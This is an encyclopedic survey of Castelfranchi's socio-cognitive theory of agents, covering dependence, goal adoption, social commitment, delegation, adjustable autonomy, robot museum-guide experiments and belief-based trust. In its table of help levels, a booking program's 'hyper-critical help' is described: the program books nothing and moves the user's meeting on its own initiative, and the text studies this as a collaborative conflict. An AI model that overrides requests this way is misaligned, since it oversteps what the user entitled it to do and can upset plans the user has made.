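# Influence and criticism of Cristiano Castelfranchi's socio-cognitive approach to agents

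## Goals, dependence and commitment between agents

Cristiano Castelfranchi is an Italian cognitive scientist known for theories of how people, computer programs and robots come to cooperate, depend on one another, make commitments and trust. Born in Rome in 1944, he joined the Institute of Psychology of Italy's National Research Council in 1971 and became director of its successor, the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies, in 2002. Castelfranchi's *Curriculum Vitae* traces the work to his research in linguistics on how goals and beliefs shape the understanding of language, for which he wanted a more exact concept than the "motivation" of the psychology of the time. Drawing partly on cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves, he defined a goal as a representation of a state of the world, formed in advance, that can guide what an agent does. He did much of his later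 work with others, including Rosaria Conte on social norms, Maria Miceli on emotions and dependence, and Rino Falcone on trust, so "Castelfranchi's theory" often refers to ideas developed by several people.

In this literature, an agent is a person, program or robot that acts to achieve goals. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true, and its goals are what it wants to be true. A cognitive agent represents its own goals and beliefs and acts on them. A multi-agent system, such as the buying and selling programs in an electronic market, is a set of agents that interact in one environment. Different parties often build the agents.

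Research on multiagent systems began in earnest in the mid to late 1980s, according to the computer scientist Munindar Singh in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, an essay in tribute to Castelfranchi. Many of the researchers came from a kind of AI in which one program plans for one owner, and their work reflected this. Some gave all the agents a common problem and took their cooperation for granted. Others explained teamwork by what the agents' minds have in common, such as "mutual belief", in which each agent believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. They treated joint intentions similarly. Neither approach explains why an agent with its own goals would interact with others at all. In *Foundations for interaction*, Castelfranchi, Cesta and Miceli (1993) wrote that interaction among autonomous agents still lacked a theoretical foundation, and they proposed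 to base one on the agents' need for one another.

Castelfranchi's approach is "socio-cognitive" because it explains social relations through agents' minds but does not reduce them to mental states. In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, Castelfranchi (1997) founded all social life on the individual agent's beliefs about other minds and, more strongly, its goals about what others should think and do. But he also held that cognition, communication and agreement are not enough to model cooperation, because one agent can need another without either of them knowing it, and this dependence still affects which plans succeed. For the same reason, he rejected the "shared mind" view of groups, according to which a team works because its members have the same things in mind.

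### Adopting another agent's goal

Goal adoption means taking on a goal because another agent has it, which differs from happening to want the same thing. Miceli and Cesta (1993) illustrate the difference with an office example in *Strategic Social Planning*. The e-mail server is down, and Carol can restart it but John cannot. If Carol needs to send a message herself, she will restart the server anyway, and John only has to wait. They have the same goal, but Carol has not adopted John's, and if her message stops being urgent, she loses her reason to restart the server even if John still needs it. If she instead restarts it because John needs it, she has adopted his goal and has a reason to act for as long as he needs the server.

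An agent can adopt another's goal for reasons other than kindness. Miceli and Cesta list several: a person's role (restarting servers may be Carol's job), a general norm (passengers on a bus give up their seats to disabled people), the duty to return a favour, and the prospect of getting something back. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a summary of Conte and Castelfranchi's book *Cognitive and Social Action* (1995), adds influence: one agent can get another to adopt a goal that is not in the other's interest at all. For Conte and Castelfranchi, an agent is autonomous if it generates new goals as means to goals it already has. An autonomous agent can therefore keep serving others, as long as it has its own reasons for doing so.

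The early formal version does not quite capture the causal link that is the point of the informal definition. Miceli and Cesta define agent y as benevolent towards agent x, for some goal, if y's believing that x has the goal implies that y will eventually have it too. Read as an ordinary "if ... then", this condition also fits the Carol who was going to want the server running anyway.

### Who needs whom

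In Castelfranchi's account, John approaches Carol because he depends on her. Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta (1992) described *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents* as a first step towards a computational theory of dependence. In the formula that Miceli and Cesta quote from that work, agent x depends on agent y for an action when x has a goal, x cannot perform the action, y can, and the goal will eventually come about if y performs it. This is strong dependence, in which x needs y. In weak dependence, x could manage alone but does better by relying on y. Autonomy is the reverse of dependence. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) treat an agent as autonomous only from particular others and for a particular goal and resource.

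In Miceli and Cesta's story, John knows ancient Greek and Carol needs a translation. If a third colleague, Marta, needs one too and can also restart the server, the office becomes a small market.

| Agent | Needs | Can do | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | the server restarted | translate into ancient Greek | Carol or Marta |
| Carol | a text in ancient Greek | restart the server | John |
| Marta | a text in ancient Greek | restart the server | John |

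John needs only one of the two women, while each of them needs him, so he can offer his Greek to whoever asks less in return. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, call John's position OR-dependence. If the restart takes both Carol's skill and Marta's password, John needs both women (AND-dependence). Either can then block the restart, and he loses his advantage. If Carol instead finds a dictionary and can translate slowly by herself, her dependence on John becomes weak and she can bargain harder.

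However, abilities alone are not enough for a deal. Miceli and Cesta point out that Carol must believe two things before John has anything to offer her. She must know that she depends on him, which she will not if she has never heard that he knows Greek. She must also believe that restarting the server is a means to getting him to translate. John has to create this connection with a promise or a threat, because the two actions are not otherwise connected.

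Sichman, Conte, Castelfranchi and Demazeau put this reasoning inside artificial agents in 1994, using what they called dependence networks. *Exploiting Social Reasoning to Deal with Agency Level Inconsistency*, a follow-up, describes the result as a mechanism by which an agent reasons about others from information about their goals, actions, resources and plans. In *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sichman and Demazeau (2001) note that the first formal model did not include plans but that an implementation needed them, because whether John needs Carol depends on how he means to reach his goal. They also distinguished needing someone's action from needing someone's resource, since lending a dictionary interrupts its owner less than translating the word.

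In *DEPINT*, Sichman (1998) works through the example of a laboratory with five researchers. The telecommunications expert can write a telecommunications paper alone, needs the signal-processing expert's help to review a signal-processing paper, and cannot review a software-engineering paper because nobody in the laboratory knows the subject. The signal-processing expert needs the telecommunications expert's help to review a telecommunications paper, so the two swap reviews. A third researcher needs someone to typeset a paper but has nothing that either expert wants.

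In reciprocal dependence, two agents need each other for different goals, which leads to exchange. In mutual dependence, they need each other for the same goal, which leads to cooperation. Sichman's agents prefer mutual dependence when they choose partners, because with a common goal neither agent has to rely on the other to return a favour. They also prefer partners whose own plans reveal the same dependence, since those partners don't need to be persuaded. Sichman built the system to illustrate the mechanism, using agents that never lie and know themselves perfectly. It shows that the theory can be implemented in a working program, but doesn't test whether people, or programs that might conceal information, choose their partners this way.

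Grossi and Turrini (2010), in *Dependence Theory via Game Theory*, wrote that dependence theory had no uniform formulation and still lacked thorough formal foundations. They suspected that multi-agent researchers wrongly saw it as a rival to game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In *Dependence in games and dependence games*, Grossi and Turrini (2011) defined dependence in game-theoretic terms. Player i depends on player j for an outcome if and only if the strategy that j plays in it is a best response, or a dominant strategy, *for i*. This means that j could not have chosen anything better for i, given what everyone else is doing (or, in the dominant version, whatever they do).

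In lecture slides on the theory, Grossi calls this the need for a favour and illustrates it with the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. When both cooperate, each depends on the other for a favour, because either would get 0 if the other defected. When both defect, neither depends on the other. When only one defects, only the defector depends on the other player. Grossi and Turrini use this definition to prove a theorem that characterises outcomes with reciprocal dependence, and they define a class of games in which coalitions can force an outcome only where such reciprocity exists.

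The game-theoretic version is more precise, but it leaves out some of the original theory. Neither player in the prisoner's dilemma lacks an ability, so "cannot do it alone" becomes "would do worse without the other's choice". Beliefs are also missing. The basic definition of a game includes only players, strategies, outcomes and preferences, so it cannot represent Carol not knowing that John reads Greek.

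Falcone and Castelfranchi's 2022 paper on networks that mix people and machines reintroduces agents' beliefs about dependence. Objective dependence holds whatever anyone thinks, while subjective dependence is what an agent believes about its own dependence. They argue that the believed network guides decisions and determines bargaining power in a real market, even where it is wrong. An agent may pay for help it never needed or rely on someone incapable of giving it. In their view, a power is not yet real if the agent does not know it has it, so an agent can become more autonomous just by finding out what it can do. They also include each agent's beliefs about how trustworthy the others are, because they think a connection is worth little to someone nobody trusts.

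The charge of imprecision applies much more to the team's own formulas than to the theory, which others have made exact. Falcone and Castelfranchi, who call their presentation semi-formal, define objective dependence as one agent's lack of power over a task combined with another agent's power over it. An agent who could do the task less conveniently still has that power, so the formula excludes weak dependence, although the accompanying text counts resources that are merely "less convenient to use". They also simplify by letting the task coincide with the goal, which creates a contradiction in mutual dependence because each agent would have to both have and lack power over the same goal. Splitting the goal into the steps of a plan, as Sichman and Demazeau had done, removes the contradiction. Both errors can be fixed, but they occur in the central definition, thirty years after the first formal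 version.

Falcone and Castelfranchi also describe every agent by its beliefs, goals, actions, resources and a library of plans, and they require artificial agents to have some grasp of what other agents believe and want. A system that learns its behaviour from data does not come with such lists. An outsider can still test what it can do, and so whether a person depends on it, but it is much harder to establish what the system believes about its own dependence.

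### Social commitment

Agents may make an arrangement because they need each other, but need alone does not ensure that they keep it. Carol, for example, no longer depends on John once he has delivered the translation. Castelfranchi took up this problem in the early 1990s, when "commitment" in AI usually meant a single agent's attachment to its own plan or belief. His 1995 paper defined social commitment as one agent's commitment to another, with obligations on one side and entitlements on the other, and distinguished it from a private resolve that several agents happen to share. If Carol has only decided to restart the server by noon, she can change her mind without wronging anyone, but if she has committed to John to do it, he is entitled to hold her to it. Castelfranchi saw this relation as the missing step between individual intentions and the commitments that keep an organisation stable.

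In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, Castelfranchi named two ingredients of commitment. The first is goal adoption by the agent that commits. The second is delegation, in which the agent that receives the commitment includes the other's action in its own plan.

Singh had separated "psychological" from "social" commitments in 1991, so the idea did not come from Castelfranchi alone. Singh credits Castelfranchi with supporting the idea when AI researchers were resisting it, with insights from social psychology, and with the clearest account of the difference between committing to do something and committing to a claim. Singh also later borrowed Castelfranchi's phrase "descriptive ontology", and *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* cites both of them for the contrast between social and psychological commitment.

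Singh turned the notion into a tool for engineers. A commitment runs from a debtor to a creditor and has a condition and a content, written C(debtor, creditor, condition, content). In one of Singh's examples, a merchant offers to send a cello string if the customer pays. Once the customer has paid, the commitment is "detached", and the merchant owes the string unconditionally. The merchant discharges the commitment by supplying the string, and violates it if the string is never supplied. The debtor can also cancel the commitment or delegate it to a new debtor, and the creditor can release the debtor or assign the claim to someone else. Both parties belong to an organisational context, such as eBay, which can penalise a seller who does not deliver.

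Commitments are mainly used in business protocols, the patterns of messages by which companies' programs negotiate, order and pay. Designers traditionally specified the permitted order of the messages but not their meaning. In Singh's approach, an "offer" message creates a commitment, and a program complies with the protocol if no run ends with it still owing a commitment whose condition has been met. Anyone who can see the messages and deliveries can check this without inspecting the other company's software, which that company would not allow.

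### The dispute over what a commitment requires

Singh credits Castelfranchi with arguing that social relationships do not reduce to mental attitudes. Castelfranchi's own position is less clear-cut. The 1997 paper places the foundation of all sociality in individual social action and mind, and it calls social goals in the members' minds "the real glue of joint activity". On this view, team members want the others to do their part, as well as predicting that they will. A commitment is more than a private intention or a set of mutual beliefs, but it still consists largely of what the parties want from each other and have taken on for each other.

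Singh treats a commitment as public, and the debtor may have no matching goal. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats has a commitment to every ticket holder, but it cannot have the goal of boarding all of them. It is not deceiving anyone, since it may have good evidence that at least twenty will not turn up. A commitment does not require beliefs either. If a friend promises Singh a lift to the airport and then forgets, we can say that the friend broke a commitment, perhaps excusably, before we learn anything about the friend's state of mind. If the definition included beliefs and intentions, we would have to investigate them first, which we usually could not do for programs built by different companies.

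That last point seems decisive for Singh's purpose, and it also applies to learned systems, whose beliefs and goals are disputed even among the people who train them. But a record of agents' commitments to one another does not explain why they keep them. Singh grants that a commitment is more likely to be effective when the debtor, the agent who made it, has the corresponding goal and enough competence, and these conditions are the subject of Castelfranchi's theory.

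The two also disagree about how a commitment begins. Singh lets the debtor create one by declaring it, while Castelfranchi wants the creditor to accept it explicitly. According to Singh, Castelfranchi is worried about threats. Without acceptance, an agent could "commit" to harming someone, and the victim would become a creditor. Singh replies that the victim can resist, ignore the commitment or release the debtor from it. The last suggestion is odd, because a blackmailer does not stop when the victim releases him. Castelfranchi's insistence that a commitment entitles the creditor to something explains why release doesn't fit this case, since a threat gives its target nothing to claim.

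Singh's account handles ordinary offers better. A shop's offer binds the shop while the customer is still thinking, and the customer takes it up by buying, without a separate message of acceptance. If no commitment exists until the customer accepts, the theory cannot describe the period in which the shop is already bound. Where acceptance matters, Singh can write it into the condition. For example, Alessia tells Bob that she will send the goods if he commits to paying on receipt, which in Singh's notation is C(Alessia, Bob, C(Bob, Alessia, goods, pay), goods). A designer can therefore build two-sided commitments from one-sided ones, but Singh argues that the reverse is impossible.

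They disagree about cancellation in the same way. Singh would let a debtor cancel a commitment at will and leave the consequences to the organisational context. He thinks that requiring the creditor's consent would prevent bad behaviour by force, which is incompatible with autonomy. On this view, a merchant who cancels and refunds the money because a tsunami has destroyed the factory should go unpunished, while one who cancels because the price has risen might lose the right to trade on the site. This works only where some institution can tell the two cases apart and act on the difference. Where none can, Singh says that either the designers made a mistake or the customer did, by joining such a marketplace and relying on an untrustworthy merchant.

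## Delegation and adjustable autonomy in software agents and robots

In the 1990s, Castelfranchi and Falcone began to study how much an agent should decide for itself when it acts for someone else. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), they call the agent that hands over a task the client and the agent that takes it on the contractor. A client delegates when it needs or likes an action of the contractor and includes that action in its own plan. They write this as Delegates(A B τ), where A is the client, B is the contractor and τ is the task, which consists of an action and the resulting state of the world. A client may mention only the action or only the result. If it asks for a result, it also delegates at least one action that produces it, possibly without knowing which.

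The contractor need not know about the delegation. Suppose Elena has a meeting in Milan on Monday, and a colleague always looks up rail strikes on Fridays and announces them to the office. Elena leaves the checking to him without telling him. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation (distinct from weak dependence), and it exists only in Elena's mind. She wants to know about strikes, believes that her colleague can and will find out in time, prefers to rely on him, and has the goal of not checking herself. In strict delegation, she asks him to check and he agrees. They then mutually believe that he intends to do it for her and has a social commitment to her.

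The two definitions attach different conditions to Elena's goal of not doing the check herself. In weak delegation, she keeps this goal as long as she wants her colleague to do the check, but in strict delegation she keeps it as long as she believes he will do it in time. The difference may be a lettering mistake in the list, but a programmer would have to choose one condition, because it determines when the client takes the task back.

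Falcone and Castelfranchi allow weak delegation between a cognitive agent and a non-cognitive one, and they require the client to have a belief about the contractor's intentions only if the contractor is cognitive. A person can therefore delegate weakly to a learned system without settling whether it has beliefs or goals. Strict delegation is harder to apply to such a system because it requires the contractor to share beliefs with the client and to intend to do the task.

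### What sets an agent's autonomy

Elena could tell a booking program to "book seat 12 on the 7 a.m. train", which leaves it nothing to choose, or to "get me to Milan by eleven", which leaves it to search, compare and decide. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, list this openness as one of four things that set an agent's autonomy. Clients often delegate openly because they are busy or lack a skill, but the 1999 paper puts more weight on their ignorance. Elena cannot know on Thursday which trains will run on Monday, so an agent with better information has to complete the plan. A request can also leave open whether to act at all, as in "if I need a hotel, book one". Delegation to an autonomous agent is always open to some degree, because the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions.

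The client may also let the contractor reopen the negotiation, a freedom Falcone and Castelfranchi call meta-autonomy. A program that can come back to Elena and suggest a later train has more meta-autonomy than one that must either book the 7 a.m. train or report failure.

Control means finding out whether the task has succeeded. Elena can look at the ticket herself, ask someone else to look, leave the check to the program, or skip the check. The program becomes more autonomous if she hands over the check or skips it.

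Finally, autonomy depends on the strength of the delegation, that is, on whether the other agent knows about it and has agreed to it. The colleague who looks up strikes without knowing that Elena relies on him is fully autonomous and can stop whenever he likes. If he had agreed to look them up for her, he would be obliged to do so.

Adjustable autonomy means changing these settings during the work. Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström note in *Analysis of Perceived Helpfulness in Adaptive Autonomous Agent Populations* that some researchers reserve the term for systems in which the human makes the change. Falcone and Castelfranchi consider it bilateral, with either party able to increase or reduce the program's autonomy. Elena can demand to see each booking before the program pays, and the program can hand a decision back to her if it doesn't understand the fare rules. Falcone and Castelfranchi link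 these changes to trust, the mental side of delegation. A client adjusts the contractor's autonomy after a crisis of trust, while a contractor adjusts its own when it is more or less confident than the client in its abilities or the circumstances.

Falcone and Castelfranchi also call adjustment multidimensional, which sets their theory apart from much of robotics. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* reports that over two decades of research, precise definitions of autonomy have mostly used a single scale of human involvement. On one well-known scale, the computer offers no assistance at level 1, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. If Elena lets the program pick any train but insists on approving the payment, she both makes the delegation more open and tightens her control. A single scale would combine these changes into one move up or down. Falcone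 and Castelfranchi can describe each change exactly, though they give no rule for weighing one dimension against another.

### Help beyond the request

The contractor has a choice too, because it can adopt more or less than the client delegated. The table applies the levels of help to one request, "Book me on the 7 a.m. train to Milan." The sub help level comes from other papers by the group, which also list critical sub help, where the contractor achieves part of the result by a different route.

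| Level | What the contractor does | What the booking program does |
|---|---|---|
| Sub help | Achieves part of the request | Holds a seat on the 7 a.m. train but doesn't pay |
| Literal help | Does exactly what the client asked | Books the 7 a.m. train |
| Overhelp | Does what the client asked and more | Books the train and a taxi from the station |
| Critical help | Achieves the result in another way | Finds the train full and books a coach that arrives in time |
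| Critical overhelp | Achieves the result in another way and does more | Books the coach and a taxi |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the client overlooked and leaves the request at least partly undone | Sees a hospital appointment in Elena's calendar for Monday, books nothing and moves the meeting to Tuesday |

The program has no interest of its own in moving the meeting, but it has still done something other than what Elena wanted. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this a "collaborative conflict". They expect most such conflicts to end quickly, because the contractor (here, the program) is trying to help and the client (Elena) usually expects some initiative, but some conflicts last longer. Elena may have arranged for two colleagues to join her in Milan on Monday, so the program has upset a plan when it had information about only one part of it. She may know that the person she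 is meeting leaves Milan on Monday night, which makes a Tuesday meeting impossible. Or she may agree that Tuesday is better and still object that moving her meetings is not the program's job. That objection depends on whether she has entitled the program to act. In the 1999 paper, entitlement means that both parties know the client is committed not to oppose the action or even be astonished by it.

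An observer cannot always tell which level of help a contractor has given, because the level depends on the plan behind the request. The contractor usually has to guess that plan too. Booking the coach is critical help if Elena only wants to arrive by eleven, but if she chose the 7 a.m. train because a friend would be on it, the same booking fails to deliver the result she wanted. Falcone and Castelfranchi also leave out contractors with goals of their own, so the theory covers an overeager assistant but not one that pretends to help while pursuing something else.

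### Tests with robots

A robot that goes beyond its instructions needs some idea of how well it understands the person. In *Investigating Adjustable Social Autonomy in Human Robot Interaction*, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2021) simulated a robot that learns how far to trust its own ability to perceive users and model their goals, and uses this self-assessment to decide how to help. They aimed to show that the robot could keep users satisfied even as its perception got worse. *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy* (Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2022) presents the experiment as the first in a series. A simulation can show that the mechanism copes with failing perception, but not whether people would welcome the help, because the designers decide what satisfies a simulated user.

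The tests with people took place in a virtual museum. In *Collaborative Autonomy* (2022), Cantucci and Falcone had 26 participants interact with Nao, a small humanoid robot that asked about their tastes and put together a tour. The robot then asked how satisfied they were, explained its choice and let them change their answers. The published reviews show that Cantucci and Falcone compared separate groups of participants and found a difference of 1.13 standard deviations (p = 0.001, or 0.007 on a test that does not assume normally distributed data). One reviewer doubted that the scenario mattered much and pointed out that the ratings were subjective. Cantucci and Falcone called the study exploratory and admitted that the sample was small, but argued that 26 people were enough to detect an effect larger than one standard deviation and that finding such an effect showed the sample was adequate.

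That argument is backwards, because in a small study only a large observed difference can reach statistical significance, so the differences that do reach it tend to exaggerate the true effect. *Autonomous Critical Help by a Robotic Assistant* (Cantucci and Falcone, 2022) also reports a pilot with 26 participants and a Nao robot, and it would be unwise to count the two papers as independent evidence.

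*Redefining User Expectations* (Cantucci, Falcone and Marini, 2023) describes a larger, later experiment at the Palazzo delle Esposizioni in Rome. After visiting the real exhibitions, 84 people each took two virtual tours with the robot. In the literal condition, the robot chose the most important works from the artistic period the visitor named. In the critical condition, it also considered important works from other periods and weighed a work's importance against how crowded its virtual room was. To make crowding affect the tours, the researchers covered some pictures with visual noise and played background noise over the robot's descriptions.

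Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, in *Effects of Robot's Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario*, give the average ratings:

| Rating | Literal help | Critical help |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the tour (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.52 |
| Satisfaction with the robot's behaviour (1 to 5) | 3.82 | 3.48 |
| Surprise (−5 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.49 |

Visitors liked the tour more when the robot departed from their request, but they liked the robot's behaviour less. The researchers had expected both ratings to improve. They read the result as evidence of collaborative conflict, in which people appreciate the outcome but are uneasy about a robot that does not do exactly what they asked. Both differences are about a third of a standard deviation, much smaller than the effect in the pilot, although the two designs are not directly comparable.

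There are simpler explanations. Visitors rated the robot's behaviour by saying how satisfied they were with its choice "compared to the artistic habits" they had expressed at the start. This favours a tour that sticks to the visitor's favourite period, regardless of what the visitor thinks of robots with initiative. Visitors may have rated the critical tour itself higher because it took crowding into account, so they enjoyed clearer views of the pictures and less noise. The robot also asked visitors how much crowding they could tolerate, so it did not have to infer this.

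Cantucci, Falcone and Marini's analysis also contradicts their claim that the improvement in tour satisfaction was independent of the order of the tours. Satisfaction improved significantly among visitors who received critical help first (p < 0.001), but not among those who began with literal help (p = 1.00).

The experiment would not have tested adjustable autonomy even if its results had been clearer. The robot picked the first type of help at random and then provided the other, so it never decided how much autonomy the situation called for. The experiment also had no comparison robot that tailored tours with an ordinary recommendation formula, so it gives little support to the researchers' claim that the results confirm the value of robots that represent other agents' minds. *Initiative in Robot Assistance* is closer to a test of initiative. In that study, researchers in Japan and the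 United States varied whether a robot helped with a table-top task when the person asked, when it detected that the person needed help, or proactively.

These robots do not address the criticism about learned systems either, because Cantucci and Falcone programmed them in Jason, a language for agents with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. They chose this approach partly so that the robot could cite its beliefs and goals when explaining itself. They contrast this with the difficulty of interpreting "black box" machine learning.

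### Levels of autonomy or interdependence?

The theory has not spread far in robotics. More than twenty years after the 2001 paper, Cantucci, Falcone and Marini wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, a system explicitly based on the theory was still new in human-robot interaction. The Italian research council's repository lists five Scopus citations for *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*.

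Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, had studied adjustable autonomy for years with colleagues before they came to criticize the idea of levels of autonomy. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), they and their colleagues called levels "incomplete and insufficient" as a model for designing complex human-machine teams, largely because they neglect how the members depend on one another. In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues explained that a system with adjustable autonomy has to work out what to adjust and when, and that it is hard to predict how a change will affect the rest of the team. Dividing a job into tasks and allocating them also misses work that the parties have to do together.

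Johnson and colleagues start from capacity, which they define as the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that an agent needs to do an activity competently by itself. An agent that lacks some of this is dependent. Interdependence is the set of relationships through which the parties manage their dependencies. A dependency is "hard" if the joint activity cannot go ahead without it and "soft" if it only offers a chance to do the activity better. One of their examples is a blind person with a guide dog. The person needs help to find the way, so the dog leads, but the person then needs a way to control where the dog goes, a need that would not exist without the dog. Designers should look for such needs and build a system whose members can observe, predict and direct one another.

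They tried the approach in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated disaster-response competition in which 26 teams from eight countries attempted three tasks. Such a contest compares whole systems under the same conditions, but the teams differ in so many ways that it is hard to attribute a result to the design method.

Johnson and colleagues name as their main influences Herbert Clark's work on joint activity in linguistics, Malone and Crowston's theory of coordination, human-centred computing, and earlier work on robots and people sharing control. They do not include Castelfranchi, but their ideas closely resemble his. Their hard and soft dependencies are similar to his strong and weak dependence, and his dependence always concerns a particular agent and goal, so it was never a single level that a designer could raise or lower. The 1999 paper also warns that a contractor who changes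 its part of a plan on its own can ruin the whole plan, and it insists that artificial agents need human collaboration just as people need theirs.

This answers the objection to a single scale, but other parts remain. Delegates(A B τ) gives the task to B, so it fits Elena's ticket better than it fits a conversation in which she and the program find the right train together, combining her preference about whom to sit with and the program's information about free seats. In the guide dog example, Castelfranchi's theory can describe the person's need to control the dog, as dependence or as control that the client retains, but it contains no step that makes a designer look for needs created by the help itself. Falcone and Castelfranchi said in 1999 that they were presenting only a basic framework and leaving its dynamics for later, and Johnson and colleagues found the dynamics hardest.

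Frasheri and colleagues, at Mälardalen University in Sweden, combine Castelfranchi's view of autonomy as the reverse of dependence with Johnson's distinction between hard and soft dependencies, which they use to classify interactions. Their simulated agents adjust their autonomy by deciding whether to depend on one another. In the first version, each agent has a probability of agreeing to help, which rises when the agent completes most of its own tasks and falls when it drops too many. Willing agents completed more tasks overall, but only when the need for help was low, because an agent that agrees to help abandons what it was doing.

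The second version added a willingness to ask for help, and agents also considered how often others had helped them. Frasheri and colleagues placed a helpful agent among unhelpful ones, an unhelpful agent among helpful ones, and equal numbers of both together. In all three cases, helpful agents could limit how much the others exploited them if they interacted often enough. This outside group used Castelfranchi's concept, but selectively. Its agents have no beliefs about why another agent needs something, and a probability replaces goal adoption.

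Frasheri and colleagues also describe an earlier search-and-rescue simulation that bears on the claim that adjustment should be bilateral. It compared teams in which only the human, only the robots, or both could change the robots' autonomy. Teams identified the most victims when both could change it.

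## Trust as a set of beliefs, and attempts to make it exact

An agent that delegates a task has to expect something of the agent that takes it on. Castelfranchi and Falcone use "trust" to mean this expectation and the beliefs behind it. They proposed a way to measure it in *Principles of Trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems) in 1998 and defended the model against economists in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000). In *Trust Theory* (2010), they expanded it into a general theory that also covers emotions and institutions.

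Suppose Elena needs a signed contract in Milan by noon and is thinking of sending her colleague Marco with it. In the 2000 model, only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust, and it always trusts for the sake of some goal. Elena may trust Marco with the contract and still not let him near her tax return. Her trust consists of seven beliefs:

| Belief | What Elena believes |
|---|---|
| Competence | Marco can get the contract to the Milan office |
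| Disposition | He will actually do it |
| Dependence | She needs him for this, or at least does better by relying on him |
| Fulfilment | The contract will be there by noon |
| Willingness | He has decided to go |
| Persistence | He won't change his mind on the way |
| Self-confidence | He knows that he can do it |

The beliefs overlap. A trustee need not have a mind, but if it does, its disposition consists of its willingness and persistence. A person can also hold the fulfilment belief without the others, since Elena can trust that the rain will stop without trusting anybody to stop it.

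Trust as an attitude comes in degrees, but the decision to rely on someone is all or nothing. Castelfranchi and Falcone also distinguish internal trust, which is trust in the agent, from external trust, which is trust in the circumstances. Elena might have complete faith in Marco but think that nobody could reach Milan through the snow, or she might think the trip is easy but Marco is not up to it. Either kind of trust can make up for a lack of the other. If the trains are reliable, for example, Elena needs less confidence in Marco to send him.

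### Does "trust" add anything to probability?

Castelfranchi and Falcone argued against a tradition in economics and game theory that treats trust as a bet on someone who may have a reason to let you down. The psychologist Morton Deutsch, for example, had limited trust to cases where a disappointed trustor loses more than a satisfied one gains. Castelfranchi and Falcone object that people also need trust for small everyday risks, and for joint work in which nobody would gain by cheating. *Trust under bounded rationality* reports a contrary argument, the "trust paradox" that James described in 2002, in which changing the rewards so that both players want to cooperate removes the need for trust. In the belief model, better rewards only make Elena surer that Marco is willing, and he may still be unable to find the office.

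The sociologist Diego Gambetta had written that to trust someone is, implicitly, to think them likely enough to act helpfully that cooperation is worth considering. In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that if that is all trust is, the word is "redundant at best" as a description of commerce. A banker who lends to a shipowner because the likely gain justifies the risk has made a calculation, and calling it trust explains nothing more. Williamson reserved the word for special relations between family, friends and lovers.

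Castelfranchi and Falcone agree with Williamson that if trust is only subjective probability, the word should be dropped. (Their quotation makes his claim look broader than it was by omitting a clause that limits it to exchanges with cost-effective safeguards, although he did apply the same reasoning outside commerce.) But they argue that the probability must be based on something. Their example is a father who worries about the boy accompanying his daughter. He asks his son, who attends the same school, about the boy's character, morals and education, and doesn't ask him for the probability of an assault. The colour of the boy's car is irrelevant, and a theory that takes the probability as given cannot explain why.

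That seems right, but economists can accept all of it without mentioning trust. They can split the chance of success into the chances that Marco is able, willing and unobstructed, and ask which evidence bears on each. Castelfranchi and Falcone's own formula does much the same.

They go further and suggest that someone might rely on another agent in one case and refuse in another, even though the overall probability of success is the same. Some people may be unwilling to depend on anyone they consider unreliable, however easy the task. If so, a theory based only on the odds and the stakes will mispredict their choices, and Williamson is wrong. The 2000 paper presents this as a possibility and gives no data. The reply therefore refutes the idea that trust is just a number, but it doesn't show that economics needs the word "trust".

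*Trust under bounded rationality* defends the word "trust" on different grounds, building on a 2016 argument by Rosanas. It argues that the word has a meaning of its own only because human reasoning is limited. If people could reason without limit, Williamson would be right that trust is another name for risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone do not need the premise of limited reasoning, because in their model even a perfect reasoner would have to form beliefs about Marco before working out the odds.

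### The degree of trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone compute the degree of trust by multiplying four numbers:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × (intention × persistence)

Each number lies between 0 and 1 and measures how sure the trustor is of one belief. The part in brackets is how sure she is that the trustee will actually act. Suppose Elena could send Marco on a normal day or another colleague, Sara, during a rail strike:

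| Trustee | Opportunity | Ability | Intention | Persistence | Degree of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marco, normal day | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.288 |
| Sara, rail strike | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.288 |

Elena trusts Marco and Sara equally, but different changes would raise her trust in each. Marco tends to drop things halfway. If Elena raises his persistence to 0.9 by phoning him at every change of train, her trust in him rises to 0.518, while perfect travelling conditions would raise it only to 0.32. Sara needs a way around the strike. If a hired car raises her opportunity to 0.9, Elena's trust in her also rises to 0.518, while complete certainty about her persistence would raise it only to 0.36.

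This is the best argument for keeping the parts separate, and it also exposes a weakness in the formula. If Elena refuses to depend on unreliable colleagues, she will treat Marco and Sara differently, even though the formula gives both the same number. A decision rule that uses only this number loses the difference that Castelfranchi and Falcone cited against Williamson.

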